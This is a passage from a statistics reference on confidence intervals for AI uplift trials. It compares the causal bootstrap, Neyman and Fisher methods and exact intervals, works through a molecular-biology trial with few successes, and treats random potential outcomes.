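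The last problem is the notation in both versions, which defines an interval with confidence level 1 − α but takes its limits from percentiles α and 1 − α. Setting α to 0.05 therefore cuts off 5% at each end and leaves a 90% interval. A 95% interval needs the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With 1,000 redraws, only 25 values are beyond each of these limits, so the limits will shift noticeably from one run to the next. Using 10,000 redraws puts 250 values beyond each limit and is still quick to compute.

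### What the theorem guarantees

Imbens and Menzel prove that, in the limit of a large trial, the coverage of this interval is at least the stated level, whatever the pattern of individual effects. As the trial grows, the studentised bootstrap values approach a bell curve with a variance of 1. The actual studentised estimate approaches a bell curve whose variance is the true variance divided by the rank-matched variance. That ratio cannot exceed 1, so in a large trial the interval is either about right or too wide.

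The interval's excess width depends on the unknown pattern of effects. In the 200-person example, a 95% interval based on the rank-matched variance has coverage of about 95% if access harms nobody. Coverage is about 99% if 53 people would succeed only with access and 29 only without it, and 99.9% if nobody would succeed in both conditions (calculated for this reference, using the bell-curve approximation).

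The theorem requires complete randomisation, in which researchers assign a fixed number of people to the access arm and every group of that size is equally likely to be chosen. It also requires that one person's outcome not depend on who else has access. Finally, the average fourth power of the outcomes must be bounded, which limits how extreme they can be. A yes-or-no outcome always meets this condition, but an outcome such as the time taken to finish a task might not.

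The participants must also be a random sample from the population of N. This is automatically true if N is the number of participants. A larger N extends the claim to people who did not take part, but few uplift trials recruit in a way that would justify this. A larger N widens the interval only slightly. As N grows without limit, S01²/N shrinks towards zero, which raises the standard deviation in the 200-person example from 5.9 points to the 6.3 given earlier. The choice of N also matters if the same people might use the model differently another time.

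The guarantee applies in the limit of a very large trial, so coverage could differ in a trial with 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other. Simulations are the best available guide to coverage at that size.

### Coverage in simulated trials

Imbens and Menzel simulated trials in which they knew every potential outcome, and measured the coverage of each kind of interval. The participants were always the whole population of interest. The 2018 draft has four main designs:

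- **No effect, 100 per arm.** Outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and access changes nothing for anyone.
- **Unequal spreads, 100 per arm.** Outcomes without access follow the same bell curve, but everyone with access scores exactly zero.
- **Unequal spreads, 20 per arm.** The outcomes follow the same pattern in a smaller trial.
- **Extreme values, 20 per arm.** Everyone with access again scores zero, but about a tenth of the outcomes without access come from a bell curve four times as wide.

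The table gives the coverage of intervals with a stated level of 95%.

| Method | No effect, 100 per arm | Unequal spreads, 100 per arm | Unequal spreads, 20 per arm | Extreme values, 20 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman variance, bell curve | 95.4% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| Aronow, Green and Lee variance, bell curve | 95.3% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| Ordinary bootstrap, not studentised | 95.2% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
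| Causal bootstrap, not studentised | 95.1% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Causal bootstrap, studentised | 95.3% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.3% |

When access has no effect, the methods give nearly identical results. With unequal spreads and 100 people per arm, the Neyman interval is too wide. Its typical standard error was 0.100, while the true standard deviation of the estimate was 0.071. The equivalent figure for the studentised causal bootstrap was 0.072, which makes its interval 28% narrower. This is close to the 29% maximum for equal arms because everyone in one arm has the same outcome. A real chatbot is unlikely to bring every user to the same score, so the interval will usually narrow less in real trials.

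Step 5 matters most in small trials. With 20 people per arm, the version without studentising had coverage of only 93.0%, because a variance estimated from so few people tends to be too low. Studentising raised coverage to 94.5%. In further simulations with extreme values, coverage without studentising rose from 91.4% with 20 people per arm to 94.4% with 200, while the studentised version stayed between 94.7% and 95.8% at every size up to 500 per arm. An analyst with fewer than about 200 people per arm should therefore studentise, and there is little reason not to in a larger trial.

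In another simulation, with 200 people in the control arm and 80 in the access arm, Imbens and Menzel varied how each person's outcome with access related to their outcome without it. As the theorem predicts, the studentised causal bootstrap's coverage rose from 94.9% when people who did well without access also did well with it to 96.8% when the two outcomes were unrelated and 98.3% when they were negatively related.

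All these percentages come from the December 2018 draft. The version accepted by the *Annals of Statistics* and published in 2021 has the same four main designs and adds simulations of how well each method detects a small effect. Its tables are the better source for precise coverage figures. The main pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures, because the formulas alone imply that the Neyman interval is too wide when the spreads differ.

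A bigger limitation for uplift trials is that every simulated outcome was a continuous score. None of the designs tested success-or-failure outcomes, let alone trials with only a few successes in each arm. The 2018 draft suggests, without a formal proof, that studentising should improve on the bell-curve approximation in small samples, and Imbens and Menzel later proved this under slightly stronger conditions. Such results usually require outcomes that vary smoothly, but a success count changes only in whole numbers, so studentising may help less there.

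### Comparison with Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test also redraws the assignment. The analyst assumes that access makes no difference to anyone, so each participant's unseen outcome equals their observed one, and then calculates the share of redraws that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The 26% figure for the Los Alamos pilot came from this calculation. Unlike the causal bootstrap, the test is exact in a trial of any size.

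To turn the test into an interval, the analyst assumes instead that access adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, and keeps every amount that the test does not reject. Imbens and Menzel argue that this approach is unsuitable when effects differ between people. With yes-or-no outcomes, the assumption can hold only if the amount is zero or 100 points, because one person's outcome cannot change by, say, 12 points.

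Unequal effects cause problems when the arms differ in size. The variance implied by Fisher's test is S0²/n1 + S1²/n0, which divides each arm's outcome variance by the size of the other arm. This equals the Neyman variance when the arms are the same size, but it can be much too small when the smaller arm has the larger outcome variance.

The 2018 draft includes a design like this, with 200 people in the control arm, 80 in the access arm, and outcome variance four times as large with access as without. Imbens and Menzel report that intervals from Fisher's test had coverage of about 86%. The formulas give a similar figure. If people who do well without access also do well with it, the implied variance is 0.016 and the true variance is 0.026, so the interval is about 20% too narrow and should have coverage of 88% (calculated for this reference).

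The exact figure is uncertain, though. The draft reports about 86% regardless of how the two outcomes are related, but the same formulas give 93% if they are unrelated and 98% if they run in opposite directions. The results for the design with unequal spreads and 100 people per arm are similarly puzzling. Fisher's intervals were typically as wide as Neyman's, yet the draft lists coverage of 96.3% for Fisher and 99.5% for Neyman. Perhaps the simulation compared Fisher's intervals with the average effect in the wider distribution, and the other intervals with the average effect among the simulated participants. That would give 87% in the unbalanced design for all three relations between the outcomes. An analyst can still use Fisher's test to check whether access affected anyone, but should not treat its interval as a confidence interval for the average effect when the arms are unequal.

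### Other ways of drawing the arms

Rank-matched pairing is the worst case only when the trial uses complete randomisation and the estimate is the simple difference between the arms. Many researchers assign people to arms in other ways. If they randomise separately within groups, as Active Site did for its morning and afternoon sessions, the draws are independent, so the analyst can apply the variance formula and rank-matched pairing within each group and then combine the results. Other schemes link people's assignments more closely, such as a matched-pairs design, in which researchers pair similar people before the trial and give access to one member of each pair.

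For such schemes, Brennan, Lahaie and colleagues (2025), in *Integer Programming for Generalized Causal Bootstrap Designs*, use a computer program to search for the worst case. In a trial with yes-or-no outcomes, the only unknown for each participant is whether the unseen outcome is a success. The program keeps the observed outcomes fixed and searches for the unseen outcomes that make the variance of the estimate as large as possible, given how likely any two people are to end up in the same arm. In the basic version, where everyone has the same chance of access, it also requires the share of successes among the filled-in outcomes to be close to the share among the observed ones. The analyst then redraws the arms using the trial's actual procedure.

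The analyst has to decide how close the two shares must be. If the arms have different sizes, an exact match may be impossible, but a solution always exists if the shares may differ by as much as one person adds to the share in the smaller arm, or 1.3 percentage points with 76 people. A looser limit makes it more likely that the computed variance is at least as large as the true one, but also widens the interval. Brennan and colleagues prove a lower bound on that probability, which improves as the trial grows. In one sentence, they mistakenly write that rank-matched pairing maximises the variance of individual effects. It minimises that variance and so maximises the variance of the estimate.

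Brennan and colleagues tested the method on the economic output of the 50 largest economies, in simulated experiments where the treatment had no effect. Under complete randomisation, the computer search found the same worst case as rank-matched pairing, as it should. Coverage was 87% for both methods and 90% for the ordinary bootstrap. These figures are low because a few very large economies dominate the data. They also took their limits directly from the redrawn estimates without studentising, which may have lowered coverage further.

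With matched pairs, the intervals from rank-matched pairing had 0% coverage. Suppose two paired countries have outputs of 10 and 9, and the one with 10 receives the treatment. Rank-matched pairing uses each country's output as its partner's unseen outcome. If a redraw swaps which country is treated, the treated country still has an output of 10 and the untreated one 9. No redraw changes the estimate, so the analyst gets an interval of almost no width around a nonzero value.

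In the same experiments, the intervals from the computer search and those from an existing conservative formula for matched pairs both had 100% coverage, but the intervals from the search were about twice as wide. The search is therefore most useful for schemes that have no such formula. It is practical for trials with up to a few hundred participants, which would include most uplift trials.

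## Worked example: a laboratory trial with few successes

Active Site's laboratory trial is a hard test for these methods because so few people succeeded. Only 4 of the 77 participants with chatbots and 5 of the 76 without completed the core sequence of tasks. Many more succeeded at one of those tasks, cell culture. Hong and colleagues report success rates of 68.8% with access and 55.3% without, which correspond to 53 of 77 people and 42 of 76. The same formulas work much better for cell culture than for the core sequence.

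### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

When outcomes are yes-or-no, the smallest possible value of S01², the variance of the individual effects, is about |d|(1 − |d|), where d is the difference between the two success rates.

Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, prove that no pattern of effects can give a smaller value. Their variance estimate is

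variance = p1(1 − p1)/(n1 − 1) + p0(1 − p0)/(n0 − 1) − |d|(1 − |d|)/(N − 1)

Here p1 and p0 are the observed success rates with and without access. The first two terms are the Neyman variance. The table applies the formula to both outcomes, with variances in squared percentage points (calculated for this reference).

| Step | Core sequence | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with access | 4/77 = 5.2% | 53/77 = 68.8% |
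| Success rate without access | 5/76 = 6.6% | 42/76 = 55.3% |
| Difference, d | −1.4 points | 13.6 points |
| Access arm's term | 6.5 | 28.2 |
| Control arm's term | 8.2 | 33.0 |
| Neyman variance | 14.7 | 61.2 |
| Term subtracted for unequal effects | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Causal variance | 13.8 | 53.5 |
| Neyman standard error | 3.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Causal standard error | 3.7 points | 7.3 points |
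| 95% interval, Neyman | −8.9 to 6.1 | −1.8 to 28.9 |
| 95% interval, causal | −8.7 to 5.9 | −0.8 to 27.9 |

These figures treat all 153 people as a single random draw, because handling the morning and afternoon groups separately would require each group's success counts.

The causal interval is 3% narrower than the Neyman interval for the core sequence and 7% narrower for cell culture. The gain is small because the subtracted term depends on the minimum number of people for whom access changed the result. A difference of −1.4 points requires only about 2 changed results among 153 people, and a difference of 13.6 points requires about 21.

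A larger effect would have given a larger gain in precision. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of people with access and 18.8% of those without would complete the core sequence. At those rates, the causal interval would have been 11% narrower (calculated for this reference). In an example from Ding and Dasgupta, with 15 successes out of 20 in one arm and 5 out of 20 in the other, the variance falls by 32%, which narrows the interval by 18%.

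### When the causal interval is too narrow

Even the 3% gain for the core sequence is suspect. Ding and Dasgupta warn that their formula may underestimate the variance in small samples. If access has no effect on anyone, the formula should subtract zero. But chance nearly always produces some difference between the groups, so the formula nearly always subtracts something, and it usually subtracts most when that difference is large.

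Suppose access makes no difference to anyone, and exactly three of the 153 participants would succeed in either arm. Random assignment puts all three in the access arm one time in eight. The analyst then sees 3 successes out of 77 against 0 out of 76. The Neyman interval runs from −0.5 to 8.2 points and correctly includes zero. The causal formula halves the variance, and its interval runs from 0.8 to 7.0 points. An analyst using the causal interval would conclude that access helped, when chance had simply put all three successful participants in the same arm.

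Studentising, which Imbens and Menzel recommend for small trials, doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the studentised causal bootstrap gives an interval from 1.9 to 8.3 points.

The next table gives the coverage of 95% intervals when access has no effect and either three or nine people would succeed whichever arm they were in. Nine is the total number of successes in Active Site's core sequence. The coverage figures were calculated for this reference, exactly rather than by simulation, which is possible because there are so few ways to split the successes between the arms.

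| Interval | Three people succeed | Nine people succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman variance, bell curve | 100% | 97% |
| Newcombe's method | 100% | 97% |
| Causal variance, bell curve | 75% | 83% |
| Causal bootstrap, studentised | 75% | 90% |

With nine successes, the causal interval based on a bell curve wrongly excludes zero whenever they split 7 to 2 or more unevenly, which happens in about one draw in six. The studentised bootstrap's error rate is more sensitive to small changes, because at a 7 to 2 split its limit is within 0.2 points of zero.

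The causal bootstrap's guarantee applies only in the limit of a large trial, and these results show that 153 participants can be too few when only nine succeed. In Ding and Dasgupta's simulations, intervals based on the causal variance had correct coverage, but the simulated trials had 200 people and success rates of at least 20%. Those simulations are a reasonable guide for cell culture, which had 95 successes and 58 failures.

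### What resampling does with nine successes

In the core sequence, the causal bootstrap's redrawn estimate can take only 27 values. After rank-matched pairing, the completed table has 8 people who would succeed with or without access, 2 who would succeed only without it, and 143 who would fail either way. Moving the 143 between arms doesn't change the estimate, so it depends only on which arms the other ten are assigned to.

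With so few values, the percentiles that set the limits can jump. Listing every possible redraw gives a studentised interval from −10.4 to 7.2 points. The lower limit comes from a studentised value of 2.44, which is reached or exceeded in 2.51% of redraws, just above the 2.5% cutoff. In a simulation with 10,000 redraws, random variation would push this share below 2.5% almost half the time. The percentile would then drop to the next possible value, 2.11, and the lower limit would move to −9.2 (calculated for this reference). Two analysts who ran the same program on the same data could easily report lower limits more than a point apart.

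The ordinary bootstrap has a similar problem. If the analyst resamples people within each arm, about 2% of resamples have no successes in at least one arm. About one in 11,000 has none in either arm, which makes the estimated variance zero and the studentised value undefined (calculated for this reference). Ratios fail more often because one arm without successes is enough. The ratio of success rates has no finite value when the control arm has no successes, and it is zero, with an undefined logarithm, when only the access arm has none. Ding and Dasgupta point out that the usual estimate of the log ratio has no finite mean or variance for this reason.

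The problem is worst when nobody succeeds. If both arms of a trial this size had no successes, every resample and every redraw would give a difference of exactly zero, so either bootstrap would report an interval of zero width, as if the trial had proved that access has no effect. Newcombe's method would give −4.8 to 4.8 points, which is much more sensible for 153 people. More redraws wouldn't help, because the data contain no successes to draw from.

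### The trial's published intervals

The table shows several results that Hong and colleagues report for the core sequence, alongside the intervals calculated above. The risk ratio is the success rate with access divided by the rate without, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Method | Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcombe (published) | Difference | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 |
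| Neyman variance, bell curve | Difference | −1.4 points | −8.9 to 6.1 |
| Causal variance, bell curve | Difference | −1.4 points | −8.7 to 5.9 |
| Causal bootstrap, studentised | Difference | −1.4 points | −10.4 to 7.2 |
| Koopman (published) | Risk ratio | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Bayesian model (published) | Risk ratio, core sequence | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Bayesian model (published) | Risk ratio, a new task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

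Newcombe's and Koopman's methods assume that every participant in an arm has the same independent chance of success, so that the number of successes is binomial. Ding and Dasgupta note that random assignment alone does not justify this assumption. The assumption does little harm for a difference in success rates, because it gives almost the same variance as Neyman's formula. The causal methods rely only on random assignment, but they need a large trial.

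After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues decided to fit a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model assumes that the effects of access on different tasks are related, so evidence from one task informs the estimates for the others. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. Its 95% credible intervals each have a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model and its starting assumptions, but they are not guaranteed to contain it in 95% of repeated trials.

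People with access completed the core sequence slightly less often, but the pooled model estimates that access raises the success rate by a factor of 1.32, because people with access did better on four of the five tasks. The larger figure of 1.42 is a prediction for a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, not an estimate of the effect on the core sequence. Its upper limit of 2.62 matches Koopman's by coincidence.

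Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, blurs this distinction. It gives the raw completion rates of 5% and 7%, then says the best estimate of uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the Bayesian interval for the core sequence, which isn't based on those two rates alone. The summary is right that "one or two lucky participants" could swing the main result. With two more successes in the access arm, the observed ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

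### The one-sided tests

Hong and colleagues tested each outcome with a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which looks only for a benefit from access. For the core sequence, the P value is 0.759. If access made no difference to anyone, about 76% of random assignments would put at least four of the nine successes in the access arm. The data are therefore no evidence of a benefit, but because the intervals are wide, the data are also only weak evidence against one.

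The choice of test matters more for cell culture, where Fisher's test gives a P value of 0.059, just above the trial's threshold of 0.05. The researchers had registered a one-sided z-test, which relies on a bell curve. They replaced it because there were few successes, and they did so before they knew which participants were in which arm. The z-test would have given 0.042 for cell culture (calculated for this reference), which would have counted as statistically significant.

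The switch was sensible for the core sequence but made little difference for cell culture, where successes were common. Fisher's test tends to be cautious because the number of successes must be a whole number. Which side of 0.05 a result falls on means little, particularly as the researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

These P values are also one-sided, so a test at the 5% level corresponds to the lower limit of a 90% interval, not a 95% interval. For cell culture, that limit is 0.7 points with the Neyman variance and 1.5 points with the causal variance, so both 90% intervals exclude zero, although both 95% intervals include it.

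### Score and exact intervals

Koopman's score method takes each possible ratio, finds the pair of success rates with that ratio that best fits the data, and keeps the ratio if a chi-squared test does not reject the pair. It calculates the variance from these fitted rates, so the variance does not fall to zero when one arm has no successes. Hong and colleagues call the interval "exact" in their methods, but a chi-squared approximation reproduces the published upper limit of 2.62 (calculated for this reference). The interval is therefore approximate, and its coverage can fall below 95%.

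In 2015, Rigdon and Hudgens proposed an exact method that relies only on random assignment and guarantees at least 95% coverage in a trial of any size. In a trial with 153 people, the average effect of access has 154 possible values given the observed data. For each value, the analyst considers every way of filling in the unseen outcomes that would produce it. The value stays in the interval if a randomisation test accepts at least one of these ways. When all three successes are in the access arm, the interval includes zero, because the test easily accepts the possibility that those three people would have succeeded without access.

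Rigdon and Hudgens's method is hard to compute because the number of tests grows with the fourth power of the number of participants, reaching about half a billion for 153 people. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (Li and Ding, 2015) reduces this to roughly the square of the number of participants, or about 23,000 tests. The method in *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) needs at most 58 tests for a trial of this size, but only if the researchers in effect tossed a fair coin for each participant. Zhang also covers matched pairs, where rank-matched pairing fails badly. Trials that randomise within larger groups still need more computing, because the number of tests multiplies with each added group.

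Methods that guarantee coverage usually give wider intervals. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) is a natural comparison because it includes simulations that combine several studies with few events. Two exact methods had coverage close to 100% and consistently produced very wide intervals, probably because the statistics can take only a few values when there are few events. The bootstrap has the same problem.

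The excess width of an exact interval depends on which data the method uses. *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* (2019) proposes an interval that uses only the arm sizes and the difference between the success rates. With 76 people in each arm, the interval would be the same for 4 successes against 5 as for 38 against 39. Observed success rates vary much more from trial to trial when the true rate is near 50% than when it is near 5%, so an interval that keeps its stated coverage in both cases has to be wider than necessary when successes are rare.

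Intervals based on a score test can also have coverage below 95%. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) found this in simulations of small trials, where bootstrap intervals came closer to 95%. The methods it tested adjust for participants' characteristics, so the finding is only indirect evidence about Koopman's simpler interval. It also doesn't show that the causal bootstrap has good coverage, because the study used different bootstraps.

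For an outcome like the core sequence, an analyst should report the success counts with an exact interval based on random assignment, or with Newcombe's interval if the exact one is impractical to compute. The causal variance is a reasonable choice for an outcome like cell culture, provided the protocol names it in advance. A researcher who expects very few successes could also choose a main outcome that more people will reach, such as an intermediate step, although success at that step may be weaker evidence of the ability to finish the whole sequence.

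## When the same participants would use the model differently in a repeat trial

The causal variance and the causal bootstrap assume that if Active Site reran its trial with the same people in the same arms, every result would be the same. But someone who gave up on the chatbot might get better answers next time and succeed, and other chance events, such as a mistake at the bench, would affect different people.

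Whether a confidence interval should allow for this variation in use depends on which effect it is meant to cover. The average effect in one run is the average effect of access given the luck each participant had in that run. The average expected effect is the average over the same participants after each person's luck has evened out over many repeats. An interval can have 95% coverage for the average effect in one run and much lower coverage for the average expected effect.

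### Fixed and random outcomes

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) compares two ways in which one person in six might die. In the game, the spin of the cylinder determines who dies, and nothing about the players predicts it. In the other, a snakebite antidote works for everyone except the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition. If the same people could go through each ordeal again, the antidote would fail the same people, but the gun would probably kill different ones. Data from a single round would look the same in both cases.

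An uplift trial probably includes both participants whose response to access is fixed and participants whose response would vary if the trial were repeated. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a similar mix of headache patients, some with a migraine that never responds to treatment and others who respond with some probability. Never-takers in an uplift trial resemble the migraine patients, because access makes no difference to them however often the trial is repeated. Users resemble the other patients, because the same person could get useful help in one run and a misleading answer in the next.

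Gelman and Mikhaeil introduced these examples to argue that people who weigh harm more heavily than benefit need random potential outcomes to make sensible decisions. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) disputes that argument. The disagreement is about how to choose between treatments, so it does not affect the use of random potential outcomes to describe a trial.

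The idea is nearly as old as potential outcomes. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) describes a 1935 paper in which Jerzy Neyman wrote the yield of a plot of land as a fixed average plus a random "technical error". These errors represented experimental inaccuracies, such as mistakes in measuring the crop. Neyman's formula for the variance of the estimated difference between two fertilisers includes the full variance of the technical errors.

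The statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected in 1952 that it was artificial to imagine repeating an experiment under the same experimental conditions but with different technical errors. He thought Neyman's question about average effects suited "technological experiments", such as tests of a batch of material that a factory will later use, better than it suited basic research. An uplift trial is closer to the factory's tests, because its readers want to know what access to a model will do in future and have little interest in how lucky one summer's participants were.

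More recent work states the choice explicitly. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) distinguishes between average effects given the outcomes that arose and average effects over the different values those outcomes could have taken, and recommends choosing a method that matches the target average. *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes* (Yang, 2025) defines a target that averages over the random conditions behind the outcomes, and notes that a trial with fixed outcomes is the special case in which those conditions can take only one form.

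Aronow, Green and Lee (2014), in *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments*, warn that their variance estimate, which the causal bootstrap relies on, assumes fixed outcomes. They write that if outcomes are random, the total variance is larger, and estimating it requires an extra assumption, such as independence between participants. They do not work out how far coverage could fall.

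### The variance when outcomes include chance

Suppose each participant's outcome in either condition is a personal average plus a chance component. The personal average reflects lasting traits such as ability, motivation and usual habits with the model. The chance component averages zero, changes in every repeat, and is independent between participants. A network failure that hit everyone at once would violate this independence. If the outcome is success or failure, the personal average is the person's probability of success.

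| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M0², M1² | How much personal averages vary between people, without and with access |
| M01² | How much the expected effect of access varies between people |
| C0², C1² | The chance variance of one person's outcome, averaged over participants, without and with access |

The variance of the estimate around the average expected effect then follows in three steps (derived for this reference):

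1. Hold the assignment fixed and let luck vary. The average outcome in the access arm moves only because of the chance components of its n1 members. Since these are independent, they contribute C1²/n1 on average over all possible assignments. The control arm contributes C0²/n0.
2. Replace each outcome by its personal average and let the assignment vary. Everyone now has two fixed values, so the exact variance formula for fixed outcomes applies and gives M0²/n0 + M1²/n1 − M01²/N.
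3. Add the two results, as the standard rule for splitting a variance allows.

total variance = (M0² + C0²)/n0 + (M1² + C1²)/n1 − M01²/N

Here N is the number of participants, because the average expected effect is still an average over them.

The Neyman variance remains conservative. Outcomes in the access arm vary because of both lasting differences between participants and luck, so their observed variance is M1² + C1² on average. The same is true of the control arm. The Neyman variance therefore estimates the first two terms without bias and, on average, exceeds the total by M01²/N. If access has the same expected effect on everyone, M01² is zero and the Neyman variance is correct on average.

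The causal variance subtracts a term for unequal effects, but that term is estimated from outcomes that include luck, so the method can count a participant's good day as a lasting gain from access. Only lasting differences in the effect, M01², should reduce the variance. If the subtracted term is based on a value larger than M01², the interval is too narrow.

Yang argues that when outcomes are random, analysts can estimate the variance itself, whereas under the usual theory they can estimate only an upper limit. However, Yang's estimator needs each participant's expected effect as an input, for instance from a hypothesis the analyst is testing. Analysts cannot get those effects from a trial where each person is observed in only one condition. Unless the analyst assumes them, M01² remains unknown and the Neyman variance is still only an upper limit.

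### An extreme case

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm. Everyone without access gets the same score. Everyone with access has the same expected score, but the actual scores have a variance of 1, all of it due to chance. Perhaps the participants are equally able, and their results depend on whether the chatbot happened to give them good advice. Then M0², M1², M01² and C0² are all zero, and C1² is 1.

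The total variance is 1/100, so the standard error should be 0.100. The causal variance is 1/100 − 1/200 = 0.005, which gives a standard error of 0.071. An interval that extends 1.96 × 0.071 on either side of the estimate reaches only 1.39 true standard errors, so its coverage is about 83% (calculated for this reference). Recruiting more people would not raise the coverage, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate.

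*Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (Ding, Li and Miratrix, 2017) considers trials that recruit new people each time, and splits the variance of the estimate into two parts. One part comes from the random assignment within a given group of people, and the other from changes in the true average effect from one group to the next. The same split works if the people stay the same and only their luck changes. In the extreme case, assignment contributes 0.005 to the variance, and changes in the average effect from one run to the next contribute another 0.005. The causal interval accounts for only the part from assignment.

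In Imbens and Menzel's simulation with unequal spreads, scores vary only among people without access, the reverse of this trial. They treated the scores as fixed, so the correct standard error was 0.071. If the spread had been due to chance, it would have been 0.100. The outcomes from a single trial would look the same either way, so the analyst could not use them to determine which standard error is correct.

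Unequal arms can make the shortfall worse. Researchers might give 150 people access and keep only 50 as controls to collect more data on how people use the model. If everything else in the extreme case stays the same, the total variance is 1/150 and the causal variance is 1/150 − 1/200, a quarter as large. Coverage falls to about 67% (calculated for this reference).

### Success-or-failure outcomes

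The extreme case can also occur when outcomes are simply success or failure. Suppose nobody succeeds without access and everyone with access has the same 30% chance of success. With 100 people per arm, the true standard error is 4.6 percentage points. Rank-matched pairing treats each success as a lasting gain for that person, which halves the estimated variance and gives a standard error of 3.2 points. In large equal arms, the ratio of the two standard errors is the same as before, so coverage is again about 83%, whatever the shared chance of success. For the example with 100 people per arm, an exact calculation made for this reference gives 81%, slightly lower because the number of successes must be a whole number.

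Most trials will be less extreme, since some people succeed without the model. In the invented trial with 100 people per arm, 22% succeed without access and 34% with it. The next table gives three explanations for that 12-point difference. For each explanation, it shows the coverage of each 95% interval for the average expected effect (calculated for this reference using the bell-curve approximation).

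| Explanation for the 12-point difference | M01² | True standard error (points) | Coverage, causal variance | Coverage, Neyman variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access always turns failure into success for the same 24 of the 200 people | 0.106 | 5.9 | 95% | 96% |
| 120 people always use the model, which raises their chance of success by 20 points; 80 never use it | 0.010 | 6.3 | 93% | 95% |
| Everyone has a 60% chance of using the model, and using it raises the chance of success by 20 points | 0 | 6.3 | 93% | 95% |

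In the second row, the causal interval is still too narrow, even though each participant makes the same decision about using the model in every repeat. The model improves each user's odds but doesn't guarantee success, so different users benefit in each run. The causal variance is therefore justified only if the effect of access on each person is stable, as well as their use. Letting use vary as well, as in the last row, hardly changes the result.

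For Active Site's cell culture task, the worst case is that access to the model raises everyone's chance of success by the same amount, even if some people are much more able than others. The Neyman variance is then correct, the causal standard error is 6.5% too small, and the causal interval has coverage of about 93% (calculated for this reference). The error is modest, but the causal method's only advantage on this task was a 7% narrower interval, and none of that narrowing is justified in this case.

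The same doubt applies to the main example used by Aronow and colleagues. A gay rights organisation telephoned 1,561 people for donations, and a random half heard an extra sentence in which the caller revealed their sexual orientation. The causal variance was 7% smaller than the usual estimate, and Aronow and colleagues calculate that the usual method would need over 100 more people to match this precision. That comparison assumes that each person's two possible donations were fixed, but some people who gave $50 might have given nothing on another evening. If hearing the extra sentence had changed everyone's expected donation by the same amount, the narrower interval would have had coverage of about 94% (calculated for this reference).

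### Choosing N

The causal bootstrap can allow for chance if the analyst sets N, the size of the population it builds, to a large number. The subtracted term then almost disappears, leaving the Neyman variance. Athey and Imbens note that this variance is unbiased if the participants are a random sample from an infinite population.

In an uplift trial, the copies in the large population can represent other results that the same kinds of participants could have had. They need not represent real people who might have been recruited. The next table shows the effect of N in the extreme case with 100 people per arm (calculated for this reference).

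| N | Copies of each participant | Standard error | Coverage of the average expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.071 | 83% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.087 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.095 | 94% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.100 | 95% |

A hundred copies of each participant are therefore enough. With that many, each redraw is almost the same as an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples outcomes with replacement within each arm. An analyst who wants to allow for chance therefore loses the extra precision that the causal bootstrap was designed to give. The interval is also slightly too wide if the expected effect differs between people, because the resampling simulates recruiting new participants as well as chance variation in the same participants' outcomes.

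The other remedy is to use the Neyman variance with limits from a normal distribution, which needs no simulation. Substituting that variance into the causal bootstrap while leaving N equal to the number of participants would not work. In Imbens and Menzel's simulations, the studentised causal bootstrap gave the same coverage and typical width whether they divided by the Neyman standard error or the causal one. A larger standard error makes the studentised values smaller, and the two changes cancel when the analyst multiplies those values by the standard error to compute the limits. The interval's width depends on how much the estimate varies between redraws, so the redraws have to come from a larger population.

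Brennan and colleagues say that methods designed for sampling uncertainty typically give wider intervals than assignment uncertainty requires, especially in small trials where effects differ between people. This is a good reason to prefer the causal bootstrap when the analyst wants the effect in one particular run of an experiment, such as one on sales in a fixed set of regions. It is a weaker reason in an uplift trial, where some of the extra width may be needed to cover chance variation in how participants use the model.

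Neither remedy suits an outcome with only nine successes. Newcombe's interval remains a good choice there and already allows for luck. The exact methods based on random assignment treat outcomes as fixed, so they guarantee 95% coverage only for the average effect in that run of the trial.

### Why simulating fresh use counts chance twice

Simulating new amounts of model use within the causal bootstrap counts some of the same variation twice. An analyst might do this to include some of the chance variation that the bootstrap leaves out. After each redraw of the assignment, the program would simulate a new amount of use for everyone in the access arm and adjust their outcomes to match.

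The observed outcomes contain one draw of each participant's luck. Among 100 people with access, some got good advice at the right moment and others gave up early, which is partly why their scores differ. The variance in the access arm is already M1² + C1². If the analyst simulates new luck with variance C1² and adds it to these outcomes, the total rises to M1² + 2C1².

In the extreme case, redrawing the assignment with N = 200 contributes a variance of 0.005, because it moves lucky and unlucky scores in and out of the access arm. The simulated luck adds 0.010, for a total of 0.015 instead of the correct 0.010. The standard error is then 0.122 instead of 0.100, and coverage is about 98%. If the analyst also follows the advice to use a large N, the standard error rises to 0.141 and coverage to over 99% (calculated for this reference). The interval is then 41% too wide and could easily include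 zero even when the effect is real.

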